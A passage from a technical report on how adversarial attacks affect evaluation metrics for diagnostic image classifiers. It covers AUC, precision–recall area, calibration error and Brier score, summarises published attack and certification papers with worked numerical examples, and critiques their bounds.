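An AUC of 0.5 usually indicates that the scores no longer carry information about the disease. Heavy noise, for example, could make the classifier give everyone nearly the same score. An AUC of 0.5 can also result from a partial reversal of the ranking. If a missed-disease attack sends exactly half of the diseased patients to the bottom of a perfect ranking, AUC is 0.5, even though the other half still rank above every healthy patient. The chest X-ray DenseNet's AUC of 0.4986 under FGSM could reflect either situation. Plotting the attacked scores separately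 for diseased and healthy patients would distinguish them.

Some papers use AUROC, another abbreviation for the area under the ROC curve, to measure something other than diagnostic performance. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), it measures how well a network's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. The paper reports that AutoAttack lowered an adversarially trained photograph classifier's accuracy from 90.79% to 70.16%, while this AUROC rose from 91.40% to 98.77%. It may have risen because AutoAttack leaves many images just across the decision boundary, where confidence is low. The rise doesn't mean that the attack improved the classifier's ranking of the images by class.

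### Training a classifier to keep its AUC

Hou, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *AdAUC* that adversarial training aimed at accuracy may not protect AUC. In their opening illustration, an attack lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 but raises AUC from 0.714 to 0.762. These figures fit ten patients, three of one class and seven of the other, with 15 of the 21 cross-class pairs ranked correctly before the attack and 16 after it. The following invented scores reproduce these figures at a threshold of 0.2.

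| | Diseased scores | Healthy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70, 0.50, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.01 |
| After | 0.19, 0.18, 0.11 | unchanged |

The attack makes the classifier miss two more diseased patients, each of whose scores drops below that of one healthy patient. The score of the diseased patient it had already missed rises from 0.03 to 0.11, passing the scores of three healthy patients. An attacker who counts only errors has no reason to prevent that rise, because the score stays below the threshold.

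AUC could not have risen if every score had moved in the harmful direction. PGD on the cross-entropy loss tries to move every score that way, including the scores of patients who are already misclassified. The illustration is therefore a good warning about attacks that aim only to flip labels, but a weaker one about PGD run for its full number of steps.

To train for AUC, Hou and colleagues replace the count of wrongly ordered pairs with a smooth loss. If *t* is the diseased patient's score minus the healthy patient's, the loss for the pair is (1 − *t*)². Each patient now appears in many terms, so a direct calculation for the running example would have 160,000 terms instead of 1,000. They avoid this with an earlier result about the square loss, which amounts to the following identity:

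$$\text{average pair loss} = (1 - a + b)^2 + V_D + V_H.$$

Here *a* and *b* are the average scores of diseased and healthy patients (not the flipped fractions from the previous section), and *V*<sub>D</sub> and *V*<sub>H</sub> are the variances of the two groups' scores. The computer can therefore compare each patient with the group averages instead of with every patient in the other group. Hou and colleagues also add a term that lets the attacker attack each image separately.

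When the classifier outputs a single score between 0 and 1, the pairs are less of an obstacle to generating the attacked images than the paper suggests. The difference *t* is never more than 1, so the loss always grows as *t* falls, and lowering a diseased patient's score as far as possible maximizes the loss in every pair that includes that patient. Each pixel's gradient also has the same sign under the pair loss as under the cross-entropy loss, so PGD would take the same steps with either. The new formula still helps when training updates the network's weights.

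The experiments used two-class versions of three standard image sets, with about one positive image for every nine negatives. The table gives AUC on clean images and under 20-step PGD. Adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Images and training loss | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: PGD | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
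| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 0.7264 | 0.0044 | 0.6833 | 0.4319 |
| CIFAR-10, AUC loss | 0.7885 | 0.0064 | 0.7528 | 0.5283 |
| CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | 0.6382 | 0.0110 | 0.6198 | 0.2681 |
| CIFAR-100, AUC loss | 0.6462 | 0.1214 | 0.6313 | 0.4065 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 0.9736 | 0.0002 | 0.9547 | 0.8816 |
| MNIST, AUC loss | 0.9904 | 0.3913 | 0.9852 | 0.9323 |

Combined with adversarial training, the AUC loss gave a higher AUC than cross-entropy on all three image sets, before and after the attack. Under attack, its advantage was 0.05 to 0.14. But the best AUC under attack was only slightly above 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and below 0.5 on CIFAR-100, so only the MNIST network kept a useful ranking.

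Hou and colleagues also say that training for AUC gives some robustness even when the training data contains no attacked images. This held on MNIST, where AUC stayed between 0.36 and 0.44 under the stronger attacks, but not on CIFAR-10, where PGD reduced AUC to 0.0064, or on CIFAR-100, where the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced it to 0.0035.

Their results also fit the concern about attacks that stop once the predicted label is wrong. AutoAttack normally lowers accuracy at least as much as PGD, but it left a higher AUC than 20-step PGD in 17 of their 18 comparisons. For one CIFAR-10 network, AUC was 0.0740 under AutoAttack and 0.0064 under PGD. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that AutoAttack searches for a wrong label and doesn't have to push the score any further.

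### Why the rare class is a cheap target

So far, each image has had its own perturbation budget. If the attacker instead has one budget for the whole test set, the drop in AUC depends on which patients' images the attacker perturbs. In the running example, each diseased patient belongs to 800 pairs and each healthy patient to only 200. Moving one diseased patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom can lower AUC by 0.005, four times as much as moving one healthy patient from the bottom to the top.

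Dai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DRAUC*, work out the cost for a simple case. All positive examples have the same score *x*⁺, all negative ones have the same lower score *x*⁻, and the attacker can change the scores directly. The cost is the average squared change per example. If a share *p* of the examples is positive, moving everyone to a common score *m* costs

$$p\,(x^+ - m)^2 + (1-p)(m - x^-)^2.$$

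The cheapest meeting point is the overall average score, *m* = *px*⁺ + (1 − *p*)*x*⁻, and the cost there is

$$p(1-p)(x^+ - x^-)^2.$$

This is small when either class is rare, because the average is then close to the common class and most examples barely have to move.

The paper's numerical example has one positive scored at 0.99 and 99 negatives scored at 0.01. The average score is 0.0198, so moving every score to the average changes the positive by 0.9702 and each negative by 0.0098. The formula gives a mean squared change of 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.98² ≈ 0.0095. The paper prints 0.009702, which is the result without squaring the 0.98. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the mean squared change would be 0.24, about 25 times as much.

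At the meeting point, all 100 scores are equal. The paper reports an AUC of 0 here, but under the usual rule that ties count half, it is 0.5. An arbitrarily small further perturbation would put the positive below all the negatives and bring the AUC to 0 under either rule, so the argument about how much perturbation the attack needs still holds.

Dai and colleagues propose training against an attacker with a separate budget for each class. With one shared budget, they argue, the attacked positives end up looking like negatives but keep their original labels, which has much the same effect as adding wrong labels. This problem doesn't arise in the same way for a missed-disease attack with a fixed ε per image, such as those earlier in the report, because the attacker can't transfer unused budget from one patient to another.

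They tested their method on images with ordinary corruptions, not on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 with 20% positives, a ResNet-20 trained with separate budgets had a higher AUC on corrupted images than one trained with ordinary cross-entropy (89.51% versus 86.20%), but a lower AUC on clean images (93.76% versus 95.68%). Separate budgets beat a shared one in six of eight comparisons on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but in only three of six on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. Nearly all the differences between separate and shared budgets were below one point, so these results support separate budgets less strongly than the argument for them does.

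### Adversarial AUC and guaranteed AUC

An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so the AUC it produces is only an upper bound on the worst-case AUC. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, also calculate a lower bound. They call the upper bound adversarial AUC and the lower bound guaranteed AUC.

The task is to detect images that belong to none of the classes a network has learned. A network trained on CIFAR-10, for instance, should be less confident about objects outside its ten classes. AUC here is the probability that the network is more confident about a random image from the known classes than about a random outside image. The attack is one-sided, like a false-alarm attack, because the attacker perturbs only the outside images to raise the network's confidence in them.

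For adversarial AUC, they use a 500-step version of PGD with five restarts, along with attacks made for other networks. For guaranteed AUC, they use interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose one unit computes 2*u* − *v*, where the attacker can set *u* anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and *v* from 0.1 to 0.3. Its output must then lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through every layer gives a confidence that no allowed perturbation can exceed. The calculation is cautious because it assumes each unit's inputs can all reach their worst values at once.

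The table compares four networks on each of two image sets, with CIFAR-100 as the outside images. Outlier Exposure trains the network to have low confidence on outside images, and ACET does the same with attacked outside images. GOOD80, from Bitterwolf and colleagues, lowers the guaranteed limit on confidence for the easiest 80% of outside training images.

| Known images and method | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
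|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01, standard | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10, GOOD80 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| SVHN, ε = 0.03, standard | 0.949 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| SVHN, Outlier Exposure | 1.000 | 0.602 | 0.000 |
| SVHN, ACET | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.000 |
| SVHN, GOOD80 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 0.877 |

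Outlier Exposure had the best clean AUC on CIFAR-10 but the worst adversarial AUC. An attack reduced its AUC to 0.110, whereas GOOD80 has a guaranteed AUC of 0.423, so GOOD80 is provably more robust. That guarantee still isn't useful in absolute terms, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. GOOD80's guaranteed AUC of 0.877 on SVHN is much more reassuring.

A guaranteed AUC of 0 doesn't prove that a network is fragile. For the CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, the true worst-case AUC could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.745. For GOOD80, it lies between about 0.42 and 0.48. (The limits are slightly inexact because the attacks used 1,000 images from each set and the guarantees used the full test sets.)

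Bitterwolf and colleagues also warn that an attack can push many confidences to the maximum, where the computer can't distinguish them. The usual AUC gives half credit to these ties, even though the network can't tell the images apart. They define a conservative AUC that gives ties no credit. It matched the usual AUC for all the networks they reported, but it is worth checking whenever attacked scores cluster at exactly 0 or 1.

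A diagnostic version of guaranteed AUC would use a proven minimum score for each diseased patient and a proven maximum for each healthy one. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, a 2024 paper on finding faults in manufactured products, takes a related approach with randomized smoothing, which bases each decision on many noisy copies of the image. It reports a certified AUC of 98.2% on images of metal grids for perturbations of up to 0.2 in straight-line distance. According to the paper, too much noise would hide the faults, and it could also hide small lesions in medical images.

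Later detectors without such guarantees can still collapse completely. In a CIFAR-10 comparison in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024), the detector with the best clean AUC fell from 95.1% to 0.0% under attack, while the paper's own detector fell from 78.8% to 69.5%.

### The area under the precision–recall curve

Like AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve depends only on how patients are ranked, so shifting every patient's log-odds by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The perturbations that minimise AUC also minimise this area, because moving a diseased patient below a healthy one can only lower it. The two metrics differ in how much each ranking mistake lowers them and in what their lowest values mean.

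A common way to calculate the area is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each diseased patient and take the average. Suppose a classifier ranks all 200 diseased patients above all 800 healthy ones, so that both areas are 1. Two different attacks each put 8,000 of the 160,000 pairs in the wrong order:

| Attack | AUC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 diseased patients moved to the bottom | 0.95 | 0.96 |
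| 40 healthy patients moved to the top | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The false alarms at the top of the ranking lower the precision at every diseased patient below them. The hidden patients lower only their own precision, so 190 of the 200 values in the average remain at 1. The area under the precision–recall curve is therefore sensitive to false alarms among the patients scored as highest risk, but it can fall so little when an attack hides a few diseased patients that the attack looks harmless.

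Random scores give an area of about π instead of 0.5, and even a completely reversed ranking doesn't reach 0, because precision rises once the diseased patients at the bottom start to appear. In a large test set, the lowest possible area is

$$1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1-\pi).$$

| Prevalence | Area with random scores | Area with a reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
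| 60% | 0.60 | 0.39 |

At 60% prevalence, a classifier that ranks every healthy patient above every diseased one still has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of 0.39. At low prevalence, AUPRC is almost the same for a random ranking as for a reversed one. In the intensive care backdoor experiment, a random ranking would have given 0.115 and a complete reversal about 0.06. AUC separates the two failures much more clearly, at 0.5 for a random ranking and 0 for a complete reversal.

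## Calibration under attack

A correct ranking is enough for a high AUC, but a doctor who reads a score of 0.3 as a 30% risk also needs the score to be accurate. An attack can distort the score whether or not it changes the diagnosis.

### Expected calibration error, Brier score and log loss

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares predictions with outcomes in groups of patients. Sort the patients into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. If bin *k* holds $n_k$ of the *N* patients, with an average score $\bar{s}_k$ and a share $o_k$ who have the disease, then

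$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\big|o_k - \bar{s}_k\big|.$$

This version measures the calibration of predicted risk. Most papers on attacks measure the calibration of confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the label it chooses. A score of 0.1, for example, is a confidence of 0.9 in "healthy". The formula is the same, except that average confidence replaces the average score and the share of correct labels replaces the share of diseased patients.

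The ECE for confidence can hide errors in predicted risk. Suppose a classifier gives 100 patients a risk score of 0.9 and 80 of them have the disease, while it gives another 100 a score of 0.1 and none of them does. Its confidence is 0.9 for every patient and it is right for 180 of the 200, so the ECE for confidence is 0. But both scores overstate the risk by 0.1, so the ECE for risk is 0.1.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each patient's score and the outcome, where *y* is 1 for disease and 0 for health:

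$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

Log loss is the average cross-entropy loss, which PGD attacks are usually designed to increase. It has no upper limit, so a few very confident errors can dominate it. A diseased patient with a score of 0.01 adds a squared error of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. If the score falls to 0.0001, the squared error rises only to 1.00, but the log loss doubles to 9.2.

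Lowering a diseased patient's score or raising a healthy patient's score always raises both the Brier score and log loss. The perturbations that produce the worst-case AUC therefore also produce the worst Brier score and log loss. They don't necessarily produce the worst ECE, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin.

### An attack that flips labels

Suppose the classifier in the running example has an average confidence of 0.95 on clean images, close to its accuracy of 0.94. An attack then flips most of its predictions, lowering its accuracy to 0.05 and raising its average confidence to 0.97. With all patients in one bin, the ECE for confidence rises from 0.01 to 0.92.

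Using more bins could only raise these figures, because splitting a bin can only reduce how much the errors in it cancel. The attacked classifier's ECE is therefore at least 0.92 however the patients are divided.

A one-bin ECE is much less reliable for predicted risk. If an attack gives 500 diseased patients a score of 0.03 and 500 healthy patients a score of 0.97, the average score and the prevalence are both 0.5. The one-bin ECE is therefore 0, even though every score is almost as wrong as it can be. Two bins would give an ECE of 0.97.

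The calibration error also depends on when the attack stops. An attack that stops as soon as each label changes might leave a confidence of 0.51. With the same accuracy of 0.05, the one-bin error would be 0.46 instead of 0.92.

Calibration can reveal a failure that AUC mostly misses. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) describes an attack on a detector of AI-generated images that altered only a band at the bottom of each image. AUC fell only from 0.997 to 0.938, but the share of fake images labelled real rose from 0.010 to 0.356. ECE under attack was about 0.25, and the detector was overconfident about the fakes it missed.

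### Calibration without discrimination

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. If it gives every patient in the running example a score of 0.20, the prevalence, then 20% of the patients with that score have the disease, so ECE is 0. But AUC is 0.5 because every patient has the same score.

The table compares this constant score with a simplified version of the running example, in which the classifier assigns a score of 180/220, or 0.82, to all 220 patients it calls positive and 20/780, or 0.03, to all 780 it calls negative. In the last row, a missed-disease attack with a 90% success rate moves 162 diseased patients from the higher score to the lower one.

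| Scores | ECE (risk) | Brier score | Log loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 or 0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.925 |
| The same scores, halved | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.925 |
| 0.20 for everyone | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 0.82 or 0.03, missed-disease attack | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

ECE does not detect the useless constant score, and AUC does not detect the halved scores, but the Brier score gets worse in both cases. Predicting the prevalence π for everyone gives a baseline Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.16 here. The attacked classifier's score of 0.20 is worse than this baseline.

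Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the Brier score can be split into a calibration part and a refinement part. When every patient in a group has the same score $s_k$, the split is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(s_k - o_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1 - o_k).$$

The first sum measures calibration and is 0 if every score matches the observed risk. The second depends only on how well the groups separate diseased patients from healthy ones. Under the missed-disease attack, the first sum is 0.04 and the second is 0.16, so correcting every score to match the new risks would remove only the 0.04.

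Discrimination and calibration often worsen together, but the loss of one does not reliably predict the loss of the other. *CRS-Bench* (2026) tested medical image encoders, networks that turn images into numbers for a classifier, on images with ordinary corruptions rather than attacks. Across 43 combinations of settings, the correlation between the two losses was 0.63. On skin images, two encoders still discriminated well while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094.

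### Attacks on confidence that keep the labels

An attacker can badly distort the scores without changing any predicted label. In the running example, suppose the attacker has a very large budget and moves the 180 true positives down to exactly 0.2, the operating threshold, and the 760 true negatives up to just below it. The attacker also raises the 40 false positives to 1 and lowers the 20 false negatives to 0.

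No diagnosis changes, but AUC drops to its minimum of 0.855 and the Brier score rises to 0.21. ECE for risk is 0.36 with ten equal bins but only 0.05 with four, because with four bins most of the lowered and raised scores share a bin and their errors cancel.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) carried out an attack of this kind on photograph classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. The attack lowers the network's confidence in correct predictions and raises its confidence in wrong ones. If a perturbation would change the predicted label, the attack tries a smaller one. The attacker needs the true labels, or a good substitute such as another accurate model's predictions, to know whether to raise or lower confidence.

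They measured the damage partly by letting the network answer only when its confidence was above a cut-off. The "average error" in this table is the error rate on the answered images, averaged over all possible cut-offs. The network is a ResNet-50 tested on ImageNet, and the attacker has its weights. (This Brier score sums the squared errors over all the classes, so it can be as high as 2.)

| ε | Accuracy | Average error | Log loss | Brier score |
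|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.01% | 0.070 | 0.963 | 0.336 |
| 0.00005 | 76.01% | 0.086 | 1.037 | 0.371 |
| 0.0005 | 76.01% | 0.269 | 1.639 | 0.562 |
| 0.005 | 76.01% | 0.555 | 3.237 | 0.718 |

At the largest budget, the average perturbation was only about half a brightness level out of 255, because the attack often had to shrink it to keep the label unchanged. With the same budget, another network, EfficientNet, was wrong on nearly all of the 20% of predictions in which it was most confident. This would be dangerous in a hospital that accepted confident diagnoses automatically and sent only the uncertain ones to a doctor.

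Networks designed to abstain were vulnerable too. The attack raised one network's error rate from 0.67% to 8.29% on the CIFAR-10 images it classified, about 78% of the total. Averaging several networks gave some protection, but standard adversarial training gave little.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four attacks that keep the predicted label:

- An underconfidence attack lowers confidence in every prediction.
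- An overconfidence attack raises it.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones, like Galil and El-Yaniv's attack.
- A random confidence attack pushes each prediction towards a randomly chosen confidence.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of a ResNet-50 and a ViT under black-box attacks. Both models were tested on everyday photographs (CIFAR-100), pictures of objects (Caltech-101) and German traffic signs (GTSRB).

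| Network and images | Accuracy | Clean | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet, GTSRB | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
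| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| ViT, GTSRB | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

The overconfidence attack lowered ECE in four of the six cases. If a network is right 97% of the time, raising its confidence to nearly 100% on every image leaves an ECE of only about 0.03. But the confidence scores no longer help identify the 3% of predictions that are wrong. A low ECE under attack is therefore weak evidence that the scores are still useful.

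Obadinma and colleagues also derive a ceiling for the damage. In the worst case, the wrong predictions have a confidence of 1 and the correct ones have the lowest confidence that keeps the label, which is 1/*K* with *K* classes. If *q* is the accuracy, the two groups contribute 1 − *q* and *q*(1 − 1/*K*), so

$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

For a two-class classifier with an accuracy of 0.94, the formula gives 0.53. That is well below the 0.92 in the label-flipping example, so this kind of attack can do less damage to a two-class diagnostic classifier than to a network with 100 classes. The formula assumes that the classifier chooses the more probable label, which means a threshold of 0.5. An attack that keeps a patient's predicted probability on the same side of 0.5 can still move it across an operating threshold of 0.2.

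These attacks can also be harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, one detector's AUC for recognising attacked images was 90.1% for the ordinary Square Attack but 54.2% for the underconfidence version. On traffic signs, though, all three detectors kept an AUC of at least 87% against the white-box attacks.

### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling is a standard remedy for miscalibration. It divides the log-odds of every score by one number, the temperature *T*:

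$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{logit}(s)/T}}, \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A temperature *T* above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains that developers choose *T* to fit a held-out part of the training data, and that temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that temperature scaling was the simplest method it tested and often the most effective.

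The claim about accuracy assumes a threshold of 0.5. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.15 becomes 0.30, so a patient below the running example's threshold of 0.2 moves above it. A hospital that recalibrates its classifier and wants to keep the same diagnoses has to raise the threshold to 0.33. If the old scores were wrong, the hospital may prefer to keep 0.2 and accept the new diagnoses.

Recalibration works well on clean medical images. In *CRS-Bench*, temperature scaling and three related methods reduced ECE by 54–77% in six tests and left AUC almost unchanged. On one set of retinal photographs, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.034.

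Temperature scaling can't correct a wrong ranking of patients, because it keeps them in the same order at every temperature. A temperature chosen on clean data also contains no information about which images an attacker will alter.

In the label-flipping example, a temperature of 2 would lower a confidence of 0.97 to 0.85. Accuracy would remain 0.05, so the calibration error would fall only from 0.92 to 0.80. No temperature, however high, could bring the confidence below 0.5 or the error below 0.45.

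Fitting a more flexible correction to attacked images wouldn't solve the problem either. After the missed-disease attack in the running example, 31% of patients with a score of 0.82 have the disease, as do 19% of those with a score of 0.03. Replacing the two scores with 0.31 and 0.19 would bring ECE to 0, but AUC would still be 0.52 and the Brier score 0.16. On unaltered images, the new scores would badly understate the risk for patients originally scored 0.82 and overstate it for those scored 0.03.

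Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | Clean ECE | Attacked ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Recalibration with splines (smooth curves) | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
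| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA, a post-processing defence | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

The two methods with the best clean ECE had the worst attacked ECE. Splines did much better on the other image sets, with an attacked ECE of 0.104 for the ResNet on Caltech-101, but temperature scaling still had 0.347 there.

Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues proposed, gave the lowest ECE under attack in this table. It maps low confidences into a higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. It therefore suits attacks that mostly lower confidence in correct labels. If the attack had flipped the labels, compression scaling would worsen calibration by making the classifier more confident in its errors.

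Robust training can also make clean calibration worse. Emde and colleagues measured ECE before and after attacks that left the labels unchanged, using bins with equal numbers of images. On CIFAR-10, their most damaging attack raised a standard network's ECE from 3.06% to 18.79%. An adversarially trained network's ECE started at 20.69%, already higher than the standard network's under attack, and rose to 25.59%. Adversarial training helped much more on ImageNet, where the standard network's ECE rose from 3.70% to 47.23% at ε = 2/255, while the adversarially trained network's rose from 9.03% to 13.54%.

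### Guarantees for the Brier score and ECE

Since an attack may miss the worst perturbation, Emde and colleagues also calculate limits on the damage to calibration. For each image, their method needs a guarantee that no allowed perturbation changes the predicted label, and another that the confidence stays between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. They obtain both from randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

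The worst Brier score then has a simple formula. The attacker lowers confidence to *l* wherever the label is correct and raises it to *u* wherever the label is wrong:

$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{correct}}(1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_i^2\Big].$$

A classifier with an accuracy of 0.94 and a confidence of 0.95 on every image has a Brier score of 0.056. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.85 and 0.99, the worst possible score is 0.080.

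ECE has no such formula because the attacker can also gain by moving a prediction to another bin. For example, suppose a correct prediction's confidence can range from 0.62 to 0.75 and a wrong prediction's from 0.55 to 0.68. The worst Brier score comes from confidences of 0.62 and 0.68. With bins of width 0.1, both predictions fall in the same bin, where the average confidence is 0.65 and the accuracy is 0.5, so ECE is 0.15. Raising the correct prediction's confidence to 0.70 improves the Brier score but moves that prediction to the next bin. The errors no longer cancel, and ECE rises to 0.49.

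Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver to search for the worst combination of confidences and bins. On ImageNet, the solver found calibration errors up to about 0.2 higher than a simpler gradient search did. But it may miss the true maximum, so the result, which they call an approximate certified calibration error, is not a proven upper bound as the Brier limit is.

They also trained networks on attacks against calibration. For CIFAR-10 perturbations of up to 1.0 in straight-line distance, this training reduced the best approximate certified error from 56.36% to 47.08% and the best certified Brier score from 36.25% to 24.87%. The networks in this comparison had provably correct labels for only 35–38% of images at that distance. The calibration limits cover only images whose labels the method can guarantee, so they leave out many of the images most exposed to an ordinary attack. The training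 made little difference on ImageNet.

### CalCErt on medical images

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, extend the idea to medical images and to networks that have already had ordinary training. For each confidence bin, they limit the gap between accuracy $A_k$ and average confidence $P_k$ after any perturbation δ with a straight-line length of at most *R*:

$$|A_k(\delta) - P_k(\delta)| \;\leq\; \widehat{\text{Cal}}_k + \epsilon_k + L_k R.$$

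- $\widehat{\text{Cal}}_k$ is the bin's calibration error on clean validation images.
- $\epsilon_k = \sqrt{\ln(2/0.05)/(2m_k)}$ allows for sampling error, where $m_k$ is the number of images in the bin.
- $L_k R$ allows for the attack. $L_k$ is meant to be the fastest rate at which a perturbation can change the confidence of any image in the bin.

A bin with 200 images, a clean error of 0.02, an $L_k$ of 2 and an *R* of 0.1 would have a limit of 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.32. The calculation leaves out images whose confidence is so close to the bin's edge that the perturbation might move them out of the bin.

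The last term is a proven limit only if $L_k$ is a true Lipschitz constant, which is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere within distance *R* of the image. CalCErt instead uses the slope at the clean image, which is quick to compute, but a network's confidence can be almost flat there and steep nearby.

Suppose a perturbation of length 0.1 can change a classifier's log-odds by 10, and a clean image has log-odds of 10, or a confidence of 0.99995. CalCErt's last term would be about 0.0005 because the confidence curve is nearly flat there. But an attacker can lower the log-odds to 0 and the confidence to 0.5. The true Lipschitz constant would give a last term of 2.5, which is a valid upper bound but useless because calibration error can't exceed 1.

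The sampling term covers the difference between accuracy in a sample and accuracy in the population, but not accuracy lost when the attack flips predicted labels. A true Lipschitz limit could rule out such flips in bins above a confidence of 0.5, since the confidence would first have to fall to 0.5, but the slope at the clean image can't. CalCErt's limit is therefore an approximation, although Fillioux and colleagues call it a certificate.

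Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 MedMNIST datasets, including blood cells, skin lesions and retinal scans, with three sizes of ViT and a ResNet-18. They used random noise and four gradient attacks, including FGSM and PGD, with *R* = 0.1. Spread evenly over a 28 by 28 greyscale image, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by about one brightness level (1/255), much less than the 4/255 in many of the earlier experiments.

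Their main measure is coverage, the share of bins in which the calibration error under attack stayed within the limit. For the ViTs, coverage was 0.90–0.99 on the eight datasets whose test images resembled the validation images. When the limit was simply the calibration error measured on perturbed validation images, coverage was only about 0.3 to 0.5.

Part of CalCErt's advantage comes from setting high limits. For the two smaller ViTs, the limit and the measured error differed by an average of 0.32 to 0.50, depending on the attack. A limit that far above the real error would rarely help a hospital decide whether to trust a score.

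Coverage fell on the other three datasets, which contain CT images of organs and whose test images differ from the training images. Fillioux and colleagues report that it was often at least 0.6 for the ViTs, with a maximum of 0.93. For the ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95–0.99 on the first eight datasets to 0.23–0.57 on these three. A hospital whose scanners or patients differ from those in the validation data could see a similar drop.

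## Measures made for attacks, and when to trust them

Accuracy, AUC and calibration error predate adversarial attacks, but researchers have also devised measures specifically for attacks, such as the share of patients for whom the attack succeeds. These measures depend on how well the attacker searched, so a good result can mean either a robust classifier or a weak attack.

### Ten patients

Suppose a classifier diagnoses four diseased and six healthy patients. For each patient, an attack searches for the smallest perturbation, measured in brightness levels out of 255, that makes the diagnosis wrong. A proof also gives a distance within which no perturbation can make the diagnosis wrong.

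| Patient | Condition | Clean diagnosis | Proven safe up to | Attack succeeds from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diseased | Right | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | Diseased | Right | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Diseased | Right | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Diseased | Wrong | – | 0 |
| 5 | Healthy | Right | 5 | 12 |
| 6 | Healthy | Right | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | Healthy | Right | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | Healthy | Right | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | Healthy | Right | 1 | 2 |
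| 10 | Healthy | Wrong | – | 0 |

With a budget of 4, the attack leaves five diagnoses correct (patients 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8). Accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and the lower figure is the attack's estimate of robust accuracy.

Class-wise robust accuracy is robust accuracy calculated separately for each true class. It is 1/4 for diseased patients and 4/6 for healthy ones. With two classes, the two values are recall and specificity when the attacker perturbs everyone.

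Certified accuracy is the share of patients for whom a proof shows that the diagnosis is right under every perturbation within the budget. At a budget of 4, the proof covers only patients 5 and 6, so certified accuracy is 0.20, and it is 0 among the diseased. The true robust accuracy lies between the two estimates:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

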